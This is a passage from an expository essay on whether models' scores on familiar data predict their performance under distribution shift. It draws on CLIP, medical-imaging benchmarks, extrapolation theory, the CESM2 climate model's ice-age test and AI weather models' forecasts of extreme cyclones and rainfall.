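The best-known evidence comes from CLIP, a model that OpenAI trained on 400 million captioned images from the web. Alec Radford and colleagues introduced it in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021). On ordinary ImageNet photographs, CLIP and a conventional ResNet-101 network both scored 76.2%. On paintings, cartoons, sculptures and other renditions of ImageNet objects, CLIP scored 88.9% and the ResNet scored 37.7%.

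CLIP differed from the ResNet in several ways, so the result did not show which difference made it robust. In *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training* (2022), Alex Fang and colleagues separately varied the size of the training set, the source of the images, the use of captions and the training objective. The diversity of the images accounted for most of the gain in robustness, and the other factors contributed little or nothing.

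Miller and colleagues' experiments suggest that the added data must contain the right kind of variety. They took networks pre-trained on ImageNet and trained them further on a specific task. On satellite images, the pre-trained networks were more accurate but stayed on the same line as networks trained from scratch. On wildlife photographs, they followed a different line. The researchers guess that ImageNet shows objects from many angles, which helps with a wildlife camera in an unfamiliar position but not with satellite images, which all show the ground from above.

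CLIP's success on drawings and other renditions is good news for people who use such models, but it is weaker evidence than it seems that old scores predict new ones. In *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2024), Prasanna Mayilvahanan and colleagues trained CLIP models on web images after removing renditions. They found that a significant part of CLIP's success on such pictures came from having seen similar ones in training. Broad data had made the drawings familiar, and the models were still much worse at what remained unfamiliar. Also, CLIP and the ResNet had the same ImageNet score but were 51 points apart on the renditions, so a buyer who looked only at the ImageNet score would have had no reason to prefer CLIP.

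Models trained on broad data can also learn shortcuts. *A Whac a Mole Dilemma* (2023) describes vision models that had learned to associate watermarks with cardboard boxes. When the researchers added a transparent watermark to ImageNet's test photographs, the models' accuracy fell by 10.7 points on average, and ResNet-50's fell from 76.1% to 49.4%. Large foundation models trained on very broad data were among those that relied on the watermark.

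### Shifts that break the line

Miller and colleagues reported several cases where scores on familiar data failed to predict scores on new data. The most serious involved Camelyon17, a collection of tissue images in which models try to detect breast cancer. Hospitals stain and photograph tissue differently, and the test images came from a hospital that was not in the training data. Models that scored 95% on the familiar hospitals scored from about 50%, no better than guessing, to 95% on the new one, so the familiar scores would have been almost no help to a hospital choosing among those models.

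Random noise on CIFAR-10 images also gave a poor fit, with an R² of 0.44. When the researchers gave the noise the same statistical structure as the images, R² rose to 0.93. This is consistent with their simplified model, in which a line appears if the shift changes only the scale of the data's structure.

A score is useless for predicting performance elsewhere if the two are uncorrelated, and harmful if they are negatively correlated, because developers who pick the model with the best score then pick one of the worst for new conditions. Teney, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, found negative correlations in the same tissue images. They retrained the last layer of ten networks, which differed only in their random seed, for one to ten passes through the data. Within most of the networks, longer training raised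 accuracy slightly on the familiar hospitals and lowered it on the new one.

Earlier studies could easily have missed this pattern. It disappeared when Teney and colleagues plotted only the fully trained versions and put all ten networks in one graph, because the differences between networks were much larger than the changes within each one. They found negative correlations in four of five further datasets. In one of them, a small language model sorted the abstracts of scientific papers into 172 categories, and the versions that did best on abstracts from the old period did not do best on those from the new one. Another of the four is an artificial set of bird pictures, whose makers linked each type of bird to a type of background in the training images and reversed the link in the test images.

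In *Accuracy on the wrong line*, Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) show one way a negative correlation can arise. They trained more than 400 networks on satellite images in which the region was a misleading clue to the object, and corrupted many of the labels at random. Among networks trained until they had memorised every label, including the wrong ones, accuracy on the old data correlated negatively with accuracy on the new. The correlation was positive when the labels were clean, and positive but weaker when training on the corrupted labels stopped early.

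This happens because a network can memorise a wrong label only by using irrelevant details of the image. Relying on those details does little damage on familiar data but much more when conditions change. In a simpler simulation, adding training data with wrong labels improved accuracy on old data and reduced it on new data, so scale alone did not solve the problem. However, the satellite experiment used a label-noise rate of 50%, far higher than a careful developer would accept.

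### Do the benchmarks contain the right shifts?

Negative correlations are rarer than positive ones in published benchmarks. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues argue in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* (2025) that this results from how people build the benchmarks.

*Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025), an article from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI (Stanford HAI), uses chest X-rays to explain the problem. In one dataset, many images of collapsed lungs also showed a chest tube, which doctors insert after diagnosis. A model that relies on the tube will do well on this dataset but miss collapsed lungs in untreated patients. If the X-rays from a second hospital also come mostly from treated patients, the same model will do well there too. The two scores will rise together, and the benchmark will seem to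 show that the model copes with new conditions, even though the tube is just as good a clue at the second hospital.

Salaudeen and colleagues derive conditions under which a shift in the data exposes a model's reliance on a clue that works only in familiar data. They prove that when those conditions hold, "accuracy on the line", the pattern in which models' accuracy on familiar data predicts their accuracy on shifted data, disappears. Most of the leading benchmarks they examined still show this pattern. They recommend looking for natural events, such as a pandemic, that break the usual connections in the data.

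This is a strong argument against treating the line as a law, but it does not show that the line is rare in practice. Researchers who accept only benchmarks without a line will find that old scores never predict new ones, because they have excluded every benchmark where old scores do. Most changes in deployment may well be like fog and new cameras. Benchmarks chosen for having or lacking a line cannot show how often a change breaks a shortcut.

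A second 2025 paper, *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues), avoids part of this problem by keeping the standard benchmarks and examining subsets of their data. The researchers trained 1,800 models to tell whether a chest X-ray shows any disease, using four collections for the training data and a fifth for the new data. Over all 71,433 new X-rays, the correlation between the models' accuracy on the old data and on the new data was 0.86. The researchers then used an algorithm to search for a large group of new X-rays with the lowest possible correlation. It found 55,000 images, 77% of the total, for which the correlation was −0.60.

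A pattern can hold across a whole dataset but be reversed in most of it. Suppose model A does better than model B on the old data. On 77% of the new images, A gets 70% right and B gets 72%. On the other 23%, A gets 90% and B gets 70%. Overall, A gets 74.6% right and B about 71.5%, so the model with the better old score also has the better new score, although it is worse for most patients.

An algorithm that searches for a bad result will often find one by chance, so the researchers chose the images with one group of models and measured the correlation with another. The correlation was still negative, even when the two groups had entirely different network designs. In random selections of X-rays, it stayed positive. On the images that models most often got wrong, it was near zero, so hard or mislabelled images alone do not explain the negative correlation.

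The largest group with a clear negative correlation made up 6% of the images in a collection of photographs and drawings, and about half of a set of online comments. The members of these groups are also hard to identify. Unusual conditions of the lining of the lungs appeared in 68% of the selected X-rays, against 61% overall, a difference too small to help a doctor recognise the patients for whom the better model does worse. The claim in the conference proceedings abstract is suitably cautious, stating only that the overall correlation "can be an artifact" of mixing different examples.

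In the same paper, Salaudeen and colleagues also tested newer vision-language models, which can classify images from a written description without training on the dataset. The result favors the view that present-day scores predict performance elsewhere. Even on the groups that the algorithm had selected, old and new accuracy were correlated, with coefficients from 0.62 to 1.00. Salaudeen and colleagues warn against reading this as robustness. The models had no specific training on either set of images, so both sets may have been equally new to them, or both may have been in their training data, since many of the datasets are public. Either way, the "old" data had no special status for these models, so the result is weak evidence about what happens when conditions depart from what a model has learned.

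### Predicting a ranking and predicting an error rate

Much of the disagreement comes from two uses of the word "predict". Someone choosing between two models needs to predict which will do better, while someone deciding whether a model is safe enough needs to predict how often it will fail.

Current scores predict rankings on a new test well when the models are far apart. Recht and colleagues' ImageNet models ranged from 21% to 83% on the old test, and over that range the old score separates strong models from weak ones almost perfectly. It is less useful for models with similar scores. The models that ranked first and fourth on the old test, at 82.9% and 82.5%, both scored 72.2% on the new one. The line relating old scores to new ones is therefore compatible with D'Amour and colleagues' results for 50 copies of one network, whose ordinary scores were so close together that they gave almost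 no basis for predicting differences elsewhere. Developers choosing among the leading models often have similarly small differences to go on.

Error rates are much harder to predict, because the slope and intercept depend on the shift. Based on the lines that Baek and colleagues fitted, a CIFAR-10 model with a 5% error rate on the original test set would have an error rate of about 12% on one rebuilt test set and about 17% on images with artificial snow. For tissue images from a new hospital, the rate could be anything from 5% to 50%.

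A correct ranking also does not rule out a limit that all the models share. If every model of the waterworks leaves out the plant's capacity, the most accurate one on ordinary days may still be the most accurate in a heatwave, but all of them will predict more water than the plant can deliver. Teney and colleagues mention a milder version of this in image tests, where models trained on infographics all did badly on quick sketches, whatever their original score.

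A better test would start from a list of changes that deployed systems have met, such as a hospital's new scanner or a new disease. Researchers would have to draw up the list before anyone knew which changes preserve the line. For models that existed before each change, they would write down the predicted ranking and error rates, then compare them with the recorded outcomes, both overall and for subgroups named in advance. If the predicted error rates were within a few points of the recorded ones for nearly all changes and subgroups, ordinary scores would be a sound basis for most deployment decisions. If only the rankings held, the scores would still help people choose a model, but they could not show that the model was safe to use.

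## The view that it depends on whether new conditions can be sampled

A list of past changes covers only conditions that somebody recorded. Starting from that restriction, the third view holds that a test can expose a hidden limit if testers have, or can produce, data from conditions in which the limit takes effect. Without such data, they can still predict what will happen if they have good reason to believe that the relation between inputs and outcomes continues in a particular way. If they have neither the data nor such a reason, they can learn nothing about the new conditions from a high score.

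This view would explain why both of the other views have good evidence. Miller and colleagues found their straight lines by testing models on labelled images with fog and labelled satellite photographs from later years, so they had samples of the new conditions. The waterworks, however, had no record of a day with demand above 100.

### Two curves that fit the same data

Suppose that a curve f fits every record for inputs between 40 and 80. Then the curve

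g(x) = f(x) + c × max(0, x − 80)²

fits them equally well for any number c, because the added term is zero up to 80. If f(x) = x, then f gives 130 at an input of 130, while g gives 105 when c is −0.01 and 155 when c is 0.01. A preference for smooth curves would not help anyone choose between them, since they separate at 80 without a kink. A preference for simple curves would favor the straight line, but that is already an assumption about how the world behaves beyond 80.

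Every learning method involves some choice of this kind, whether or not its user notices. In *Engression*, Shen and Meinshausen (2023) fitted several methods to points from a cubic curve with inputs between −2 and 2. Outside that range, a random forest, which averages many decision trees, predicted a constant value. Neural networks fitted the data almost perfectly, but their predictions outside the range went in arbitrary directions.

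Shen and Meinshausen also define a measure of how much uncertainty an assumption leaves beyond the data. It is the largest gap, within a distance δ of the data, between any two curves that the assumption allows and that agree on the data. The gap is zero for straight lines and infinite for curves that are only required to keep rising. For curves that change by at most L units per unit of input, it is 2Lδ. With L = 1 and δ = 50, this is the 100-unit range that was too wide for the engineer at the waterworks to use for planning.

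### What an extrapolation assumption buys

A stronger assumption gives a narrower range. Pfister and Bühlmann (2024), in *Extrapolation-Aware Nonparametric Statistical Inference*, assume that the curve is never steeper or flatter outside the data than it is somewhere inside them. If its slope between 40 and 80 varies from m to M, then for any x above 80

f(80) + m × (x − 80) ≤ f(x) ≤ f(80) + M × (x − 80).

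For example, if f(80) is 70 and the slope stays between 0.5 and 1, the value at 130 must lie between 95 and 120. These bounds follow from the data and the assumed slope range, and they widen with distance from 80.

Pfister and Bühlmann tested this on two real datasets, predicting the dry mass of a tree's foliage from the area of its crown in one and the age of a shellfish from its measurements in the other. They built intervals that should contain 80% of the true values. When they split the data at random, the intervals from standard methods contained close to 80%. They then sorted the trees and shellfish by size, divided them into eight groups and withheld one group at a time. On some of those groups, the standard intervals contained too few of the true values. The intervals based on the slope assumption still contained enough of them, although they were somewhat wider than necessary.

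This is encouraging, but it tests the assumption only inside the full dataset, and Pfister and Bühlmann say that nobody can check it beyond the data. In the waterworks example, delivery rises by exactly one unit per unit of demand between 40 and 80, so m and M are both 1 and the two bounds meet at 130, but the true delivery is 100. The engineer's weaker assumption gave a range that contained the truth but was too wide to be useful. The stronger assumption gives a single wrong number with no uncertainty, because assuming that nothing unusual happens to the slope outside the data rules out the kind of limit that a tester is worried about.

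So the justification for extrapolating has to come from something other than the model's fit to the data. Pfister and Bühlmann contrast two cases. Physicists can measure gravity in a laboratory and use it to calculate the energy for a rocket launch, because they know the laws that connect the two. Doctors who have tested a drug only on adults can't predict its effect on infants in the same way, because they don't fully understand how that effect depends on age. At the waterworks, the pump's specification would be more useful for predicting what happens in new conditions than data from another thousand quiet days.

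Sometimes the data extend further than they seem to. Most statistical models add random noise to the outcome:

Y = g(X) + η.

Shen and Meinshausen instead consider noise that enters before the curve does its work:

Y = g(X + η).

Suppose the waterworks records demand only as an estimate made the evening before, and real demand can differ from it by up to 30 units. On days with an estimate of 80, real demand ranges from 50 to 110, but deliveries range from 50 to 100. The limit therefore affects the recorded deliveries, even though no recorded estimate is above 80.

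Shen and Meinshausen prove that, under certain conditions, a method that learns the whole distribution of outcomes can recover the curve beyond the data, up to a distance equal to the largest noise value. Their proof requires a curve that keeps rising, so it doesn't cover a hard cap like this one. They also tested the method on 590 prediction problems built from real data, with test inputs outside the training range. Its error was more than 10% above that of the best method in 28% of the problems, compared with 54% for linear regression and 56% for a neural network trained in the usual way. Nothing in the training data identifies in advance the problems where the method does badly.

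### Four ways to get the data

In a hindcast, developers build a model only from data up to a past date and have it predict what came after. The later data contain real changes in both the inputs and their relation to the outcome, including changes nobody would have thought to simulate.

Machine-learning researchers have built benchmarks on this principle. Huaxiu Yao and colleagues assembled *Wild-Time* (2022) from five datasets that span many years, including hospital records and news headlines, and tested 13 training methods on it. Performance averaged about 20% lower on later data than on data from the training period. *TabReD* (2024), by Ivan Rubachev and colleagues, split eight industry datasets by time. The methods ranked differently than they did under random splits, so a company that relied on a random split could have chosen the wrong method.

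A hindcast can only reveal limits that took effect during the later period. A model trained on data up to 2014 and tested on 2015 to 2019 may pass easily and still fail in a pandemic. The tested model also differs from the one people will use, so strictly speaking the hindcast tests a training method. Comparisons between models are harder to interpret when their training data end in different years. Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the record*, tested four AI weather models on the year 2022, but one model's training data ended in 2018 and another's in 2021. The first model's longer gap between training data and test year might account for part of any difference between the two.

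Feeding older inputs to a present-day model tests the system that people use. A hospital could run its current sepsis model on records from the first months of COVID-19 and compare the warnings with what happened to the patients. The main danger is leakage, which occurs when the training data contain information that the test assumes the model does not have. A language model that correctly "predicts" the course of an old financial crisis may have been trained on accounts of it. Some researchers avoid this by training language models only on old text, which turns the test into a hindcast. Old inputs can also make a good model look bad, for example if a hospital recorded blood tests in different units in 1995.

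Developers can remove the most unusual examples from the training data and use them as the test, as weather researchers have done with the strongest storms. Navarro, Ortega-Kral and colleagues (2026) did this with about 45,000 driving scenes in *CONTROLLEDSHIFTS*. They trained four models to predict where road users will move over the next few seconds, plus a deliberately simple one with no information about the map or other road users.

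When they split the scenes at random, the models' error in predicting final positions was on average only 0.6% higher on the test scenes than on the validation scenes, which resembled the training data. They then withheld 15% of the scenes in three different ways:

| Withheld scenes | Average rise in final-position error |
|---|---|
| Most road users irrelevant to the car's path | 21% |
| Highest safety relevance | 11% |
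| Unusual road layouts | 13% |

Unfamiliarity may not explain all of such a rise, because dangerous scenes could be harder to predict even for a model that had trained on many of them. To separate the two effects, researchers would have to train a second model on similar scenes and test both models on the same withheld ones. Navarro and colleagues also deleted the irrelevant road users from the withheld scenes before the test, which may have contributed to the 21%.

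The result for road layouts is more convincing. The withheld roads were mostly long, straight corridors, which should be easier, and the error of the simple model without a map fell by 5%, but the errors of the other four models rose by 8% to 37%. Difficulty can't easily explain those increases, so these models probably depended on the kinds of road in their training data. The exact sizes of the changes are less certain, because Navarro and colleagues trained each model only once per split, and D'Amour and colleagues' experiments showed how much performance in new conditions can depend on the random seed.

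A test that withholds extreme cases can't go beyond what has already happened, because even the most extreme of them has already been recorded. Testers also have to choose what counts as extreme, and splitting the data by road layout would not expose a weakness that appears only in snow.

A simulator can produce conditions that have never occurred and change one variable at a time, but its results depend on the mechanisms its builders included. If they leave the capacity limit out of a waterworks simulator, it will show the waterworks delivering 130 units in the heatwave and confirm the faulty model. Simulation can also produce misleading failures. Navarro and colleagues warn that a prediction model may do badly against simulated hostile drivers because their cars move implausibly. Evaluators therefore need to check both simulated passes and simulated failures against the real mechanism.

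### A climate model and the last ice age

Climate science has an unusually complete example of an old record revealing a fault that modern data had not. The Community Earth System Model version 2 (CESM2), from the US National Center for Atmospheric Research (NCAR), calculates the climate from physical equations rather than learning it from examples. But clouds involve processes too small for its grid, so its developers represent these processes with approximate rules.

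The climate model CESM2 reproduced the warming of the twentieth century and matched observations better than its predecessor, CESM1, on many measures, including the amount of liquid water in clouds over the Southern Ocean. But its climate sensitivity, the eventual warming after a doubling of carbon dioxide, was very high, at about 5.6 °C. Climate models had traditionally given values of 1.5 to 4.5 °C, according to Eos, the magazine of the American Geophysical Union.

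Twentieth-century temperatures could not settle whether that was right. Greenhouse gases warmed the planet during that period, while aerosols, the fine particles from burning fuel, cooled it. Very roughly,

warming = sensitivity × (greenhouse effect − aerosol effect).

A model that is too sensitive can match the temperature record if its aerosols also cool too much. To use invented numbers, a sensitivity of 1 with a warming effect of 3 and an aerosol cooling effect of 2 gives a warming of 1 × (3 − 2) = 1. A sensitivity of 2 gives the same warming if the cooling effect is 2.5, because 2 × (3 − 2.5) = 1. CESM2's developers had adjusted the influence of aerosols on clouds to match the temperature record, which makes the match even weaker evidence.

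Jiang Zhu and colleagues simulated a period in which these errors would not cancel, the Last Glacial Maximum, which was the coldest part of the last ice age, about 21,000 years ago. They lowered carbon dioxide to 190 parts per million, roughly a third below its pre-industrial level, and added the ice sheets of the time. They left aerosol emissions at the pre-industrial level, so an excessive aerosol effect could no longer offset an excessive sensitivity.

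*Assessment of Equilibrium Climate Sensitivity of the Community Earth System Model* (2021) reported that the simulated planet cooled by more than 11 °C. Estimates from natural archives, such as chemical traces in sea-floor sediments, put the true cooling at about 5.6 °C, with a 95% range of 4.4 to 6.8 °C. NCAR's *CESM2 Last Glacial Maximum Simulation* attributes the excess cooling to clouds, whose effect on reflected sunlight amplified temperature changes too strongly.

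The group then searched for the fault by changing one part of the cloud rules at a time. To save computing time, they used a coarser grid, on which the standard model cooled by 9.0 °C.

| Version of CESM2 | Ice-age cooling (°C) | Climate sensitivity (°C) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 9.0 | 6.1 |
| CESM1's rules for turbulence and shallow clouds | 8.9 | 6.2 |
| CESM1's rules for droplets and ice crystals | 6.3 | 4.3 |
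| CESM1's rules for how ice forms | 5.9 | 3.8 |
| Cap on the number of ice crystals removed | 6.9 | 5.0 |
| Shorter time steps for droplets and crystals | 8.2 | 4.8 |
| Cap removed and shorter time steps | 6.4 | 4.0 |

Restoring the old turbulence rules made almost no difference, so the group ruled out the new ones as the cause. The problem was in the ice code, which capped the number of crystals in a cloud for no good physical reason. After the group removed the cap and shortened the time steps, the simulated cooling fell within the range from the natural archives. The corrected model still reproduced twentieth-century warming well, with a sensitivity of about 4 °C. The two versions therefore both agreed with the modern record, but differed by about 2 °C on how much warming a doubling of carbon dioxide would cause.

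CESM2's error seems unlikely to be limited to cold climates, because the model also overestimated temperatures in two warm periods of the distant past. Modern satellite studies of individual cloud processes had also suggested that models like CESM2 exaggerated the response of shallow tropical clouds. But other evidence from modern clouds seemed to support the higher sensitivity, and the ice age provided much clearer evidence.

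### When a historical test is valid

The ice-age test worked because several things were true at once, and a short calculation shows what they are. Let x be an old condition, f(x) the model's prediction for it and y the recorded outcome. Write then(x) for what really happened and now(x) for what would happen under the same condition today. The difference between prediction and record is

f(x) − y = [f(x) − now(x)] + [now(x) − then(x)] + [then(x) − y].

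Testers see only the total, but they want to know the first bracket, which is the model's error under today's mechanism. The second bracket is the change in the mechanism since the record was made, and the third is the error in the record. If either of these is large, it can make a sound model seem to fail or a faulty one seem to pass. At the waterworks with the extra pump, the model's error of 15 and the lost capacity of 15 cancelled out, so the faulty model seemed to pass.

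**The old conditions must move the variable that matters.** Even if the last two brackets are zero, the first is informative only if the limit binds at x. This condition is the hardest to meet because someone has to suspect the right variable. Zhu and colleagues had a clue, since CESM2's sensitivity was well above the traditional range. Critics can fairly object that the third view gives no method for finding such clues. It helps testers choose data once they have thought of a limit, but it helps little with limits that nobody has imagined.

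**The mechanism must not have changed.** Water froze in clouds 21,000 years ago by the same physical laws as today, so Zhu and colleagues had good reason to use that period as a test. People and institutions change more. Google's changes to its search engine altered what people typed, so flu searches from before those changes would be a poor test of a model built afterwards. Historical tests are therefore most trustworthy for physical systems.

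**The records must be accurate enough for the question.** The natural archives leave more than 2 °C of uncertainty about ice-age cooling, which would be too much to choose between two good models. They were accurate enough to show that CESM2 was wrong, because it simulated cooling more than 4 °C beyond the cold end of the range. Modern records can be inadequate too. Van Velthoven and colleagues found that the ranking of weather models for 2020 could reverse when they changed only the dataset they treated as the truth.

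**The recorded outcome must not leak into the model.** A model trained on the outcome can reproduce it and still be wrong about a slightly different case. Developers can cause the same problem by adjusting a model until it matches the record. Leakage usually makes a test too easy, so it casts doubt on a pass, but a failure still counts. The ice age is no longer an independent test of the corrected CESM2, because the group chose the corrections by how well they reproduced it. A past warm period that played no part in that choice would be a better test.

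## What withheld and historical weather reveals

Weather forecasting meets the conditions for a valid historical test better than most fields, because the physics stays the same and detailed global records cover more than forty years. Weather services also run models that solve the equations of the atmosphere, so when an AI model fails to predict a storm, researchers can check whether those models could have predicted it.

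AI weather models learn from a reanalysis, a reconstruction of past weather over the whole globe. To make one, a weather centre runs a physics-based model through past decades and keeps correcting it with the observations of the time. The usual choice is ERA5, from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). An AI model typically receives the state of the atmosphere at one moment, x(t), and predicts the state six hours later:

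x(t + 6 h) = M(x(t), θ),

where θ stands for the network's adjustable numbers. Training changes θ until the predictions come as close as possible, on average, to the recorded states. A five-day forecast takes 20 such steps, each starting from the last prediction. Nobody gives the model the laws of motion, so it has to learn how storms grow from examples.

AI weather models depend partly on the physics-based models they are compared with. Beucler, Neelin and colleagues (2026) point out in *Artificial Intelligence Pathways from Weather to Climate* that physics-based models produce the reanalyses on which AI models train, and usually the starting states for their forecasts. They also explain why AI models tend to make extremes too mild. A model that minimises squared error does best by predicting the average of the possible outcomes. If the pressure at a storm's centre is equally likely to reach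 960 or 990 hectopascals (hPa), the best single forecast is 975, even though neither outcome is close to that. A forecast that is too mild therefore doesn't prove that the model lacked examples of extremes, and separating the two causes takes a controlled experiment.

### Cyclones removed from the training data

Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) ran such an experiment in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* They removed strong tropical cyclones from the data used to train FourCastNet, an AI weather model, so that these storms became "gray swans", weather events that are physically possible but stronger than anything in the training data. The lower the pressure at a cyclone's centre, the stronger the storm. In ERA5, storms of Category 3 to 5 on the hurricane scale roughly correspond to pressures below 988 hPa, and the researchers counted a storm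 as Category 5, the strongest class, if its pressure stayed below 970 hPa for at least 12 hours.

| Version of FourCastNet | What the team removed from the 1979–2015 data |
|---|---|
| Full | Nothing |
| No strong cyclones | Every moment with a pressure below 988 hPa anywhere in the tropics, about 25% of the data |
| Random removal | The same amount of data, chosen at random from moments without strong cyclones |
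| No strong Pacific cyclones | Every moment with such a pressure in the tropical Western Pacific |
| No strong Atlantic cyclones | Every moment with such a pressure in the tropical North Atlantic |

The version with random removal is the important control because its training data was as limited as that of the version without strong cyclones, and spread over the seasons in the same way, but included every strong cyclone. The team trained each version five times from different random seeds, for 25 models in all. They tested the models on all 20 storms from 2018 to 2023 that reached Category 5 in ERA5. Each model forecast every storm from 51 slightly different initial states, so each version made 255 forecasts per storm.

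In 2023 the winds of Hurricane Lee, one of the 20, increased by 140 km/h within 24 hours. Almost all the forecasts from the full and random-removal versions went below 970 hPa, although about a day late. The version without strong cyclones predicted that Lee would weaken at first and then strengthen very slowly, and its forecasts stayed above 980 hPa for all five days. People relying on those forecasts would have prepared for a moderate Category 3 storm and would have seen no sign in them that they were wrong.

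The other storms showed the same pattern. When forecasts began a day before a storm passed 988 hPa, the version trained without strong cyclones had some skill on the first day, but the predicted strengthening slowed sharply as the storm approached that pressure. When forecasts began a day after the storm had passed 988 hPa, this version predicted that the storm would weaken towards the range in its training data. None of its forecasts reached the storms' lowest recorded pressures. The full and random-removal versions also predicted storms that were somewhat too weak, as expected from the averaging effect, but by much less.

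The standard scores did not show any of this. All three versions forecast global weather, tropical weather and weaker cyclones about equally well. They even predicted the paths of the Category 5 storms with similar accuracy, because a cyclone's path depends mostly on large-scale winds, which are not rare. This is strong evidence that ordinary tests miss such limits, since the researchers knew which versions had the limit, and all three scored about the same on those tests.

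The experiment may overstate the limit somewhat. To remove the strong cyclones, the team also had to remove the 12 hours before each one passed 988 hPa. Suppose half of all storms at 992 hPa deepen by 10 hPa over the next 12 hours and the other half don't change. In the full data, such storms deepen by an average of 5 hPa. In the reduced data, the average is zero because only the storms that didn't change are left. The training data therefore lacked strong cyclones and also gave the model false evidence that storms stop strengthening near 988 hPa. Any test that withholds extremes has this side effect to some degree. In a natural record, this bias would affect only the few storms close to the all-time extreme.

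The versions that did well had not learned the physics of cyclones either. Above the lowest layer of the atmosphere, the forces in a cyclone approximately balance:

g × ∂Z/∂r = V²/r + f × V,

where Z is the height of a given pressure level, r the distance from the storm's centre, V the speed of the wind around it, g the acceleration due to gravity and f a measure of the effect of the Earth's rotation. The storms in ERA5 satisfy this equation. The forecast storms violated it within about 200 km of their centres, and the full version was no more consistent than the version without strong cyclones. Like the network that predicted orbits without Newton's law, the full version made useful forecasts without respecting the basic balance of forces. Its advantage came from having seen similar storms.

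Sun and colleagues chose FourCastNet, an early AI weather model, partly because it takes little compute to train. They conjecture that newer models have the same limit because they learn in much the same way. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (2026) evaluated three newer models that produce probability forecasts, using 178 tropical cyclones. Two of them improved on ECMWF's physics-based forecasts by a larger margin near cyclones than over the globe as a whole. This is progress on cyclones, but the models' training data still included strong cyclones, so the result doesn't show that the models can extrapolate.

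### Events seen in other places

The versions trained without strong cyclones in one ocean did much better than the version trained without any. They predicted strengthening for every Category 5 storm in that ocean, and in many of their forecasts the pressure fell well below 970 hPa. For 3 of the 13 storms in the Western Pacific, the version trained without strong cyclones there did about as well as the full version. The remaining gap may simply reflect fewer examples, because the Western Pacific accounted for about half of the data that the team removed from the version without any strong cyclones. The result surprised the researchers because the inputs indirectly reveal location, so a network could have learned separate rules for each ocean.

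The training data without strong tropical cyclones still included many storms outside the tropics with pressures below 988 hPa. Those storms get their energy from contrasts between warm and cold air, while tropical cyclones get theirs from the heat released when water vapour condenses. Lower pressure reliably means stronger wind in the tropics, but the relation is much looser elsewhere, so the model learned little about strong tropical cyclones from these storms.

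A second paper, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues' *Predicting Beyond Training Data via Extrapolation versus Translocation* (2025), distinguishes two ways a model could forecast an event without local precedent. It could extrapolate from weaker events of the same kind in the same area, or it could use events of the same kind that were at least as strong but happened elsewhere, which the paper calls translocation. A waterworks model trained only on quiet days at one plant would have to extrapolate to a heatwave. If it had been trained on many plants of the same design, its training data might have included one of them running short.

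The paper applies this distinction to the storm that flooded Dubai on 16 April 2024. Dubai's airport recorded 144 mm of rain, about a year and a half's worth, according to Magnusson, Hewson and Chevallier in *Unprecedented rainfall in the United Arab Emirates*. In ERA5, average rainfall over a 100 by 100 km square around the city peaked at 60 mm in 12 hours. The highest value for that square in the AI models' training data was 33 mm.

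Five days ahead, two of three AI models, Google DeepMind's GraphCast and ECMWF's AIFS, predicted a peak of more than 50 mm. GraphCast had already predicted more than 40 mm eight days ahead. The third model, FuXi, got the timing right, but its five-day forecast peaked below the previous maximum of 33 mm. ECMWF's physics-based model also forecast the storm well, so unpredictability does not explain FuXi's error.

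GraphCast and AIFS were trained on many storms of the same type as the one in Dubai, with as much rain or more, in other parts of the Northern Hemisphere. They seem to have extrapolated because the rainfall was nearly twice the highest in their training data for Dubai. The wind and the humidity around Dubai that day were each within their recorded range, so checking them separately would have shown nothing unprecedented. The combination of a strong south wind and very moist air was new there, but it had occurred elsewhere.

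To find out whether the models could have used such storms, the researchers traced which parts of the globe affected the prediction for Dubai. Both models drew on a very wide area, so they could have learned from distant storms, though this doesn't prove that they did. The researchers also trained the models a little further on modified data. The results pointed to translocation, and the paper reports no evidence of extrapolation. However, the researchers didn't retrain GraphCast or AIFS from scratch without the similar storms because it would have cost too much, so the case for translocation is weaker than in the cyclone experiment.

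FuXi was trained on the same reanalysis and still underestimated the rain, so similar storms elsewhere in the training data are not enough for a good forecast. The models also forecast some events poorly even though they were within the worldwide range. The researchers attribute this partly to neural networks' difficulty in learning fine spatial detail, which more examples of rare storms would not necessarily fix.

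The 2026 review *Comparing Data-Driven and Numerical Weather Prediction Forecasts of Extreme Weather* concludes that a local weather record is not necessarily unprecedented in a global training set. This matters for the current dispute over whether AI models fail on record-breaking weather, because weather services keep records by location, while a global model learns from all locations.

### Forecasts from colder and warmer climates

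Rackow, Koldunov and colleagues (2024), in *Robustness of AI-Based Weather Forecasts in a Changing Climate*, changed the average climate instead of the strength of the storms. They used early versions of AIFS, GraphCast and Huawei's Pangu-Weather without retraining them. No model's training data fell outside 1979 to 2021. With each model, they made a ten-day forecast from every day of three years.

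| Year | Climate | Source of the starting states |
|---|---|---|
| 1955 | About 1.4 °C colder than 2023 | ERA5 |
| 2023 | Present day | ECMWF's analysis of observations |
| 2049 | About 1.5 °C warmer than 2023 | A physics-based climate simulation |

The models kept most of their skill. Their temperature errors were about as large for 2049 as for 2023, and somewhat larger for 1955. Some of the extra error for 1955 may come from the record, which relies on about 5,000 land observations a day, compared with 10,000 to 20,000 in later decades.

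But the forecasts also drifted towards the climate of the training data. In forecasts started from 2049 conditions, AIFS cooled by 0.04 °C a day and Pangu-Weather by 0.07 °C. Pangu-Weather cools by about 0.03 °C a day even in the present climate, so the warmer climate adds about as much cooling to its forecasts as to those of AIFS. GraphCast's global average temperature hardly changed, but only because too much cooling over land offset too much warming over the tropical oceans. In forecasts started from 1955 conditions, AIFS and GraphCast instead warmed by about 0.3 °C in ten days.

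A drift of 0.4 °C in the global average is minor in a ten-day forecast but could be serious in a climate simulation that runs for decades, if it continued. Rackow and colleagues traced some of the drift to the models' lack of sea-ice input. All three models cooled strongly over the Weddell Sea, off Antarctica, where much of the sea ice had disappeared in the simulated 2049. Without that input, they moved back towards the temperatures that went with the ice of the training period. The missing input had caused little error before because the ice was usually there.

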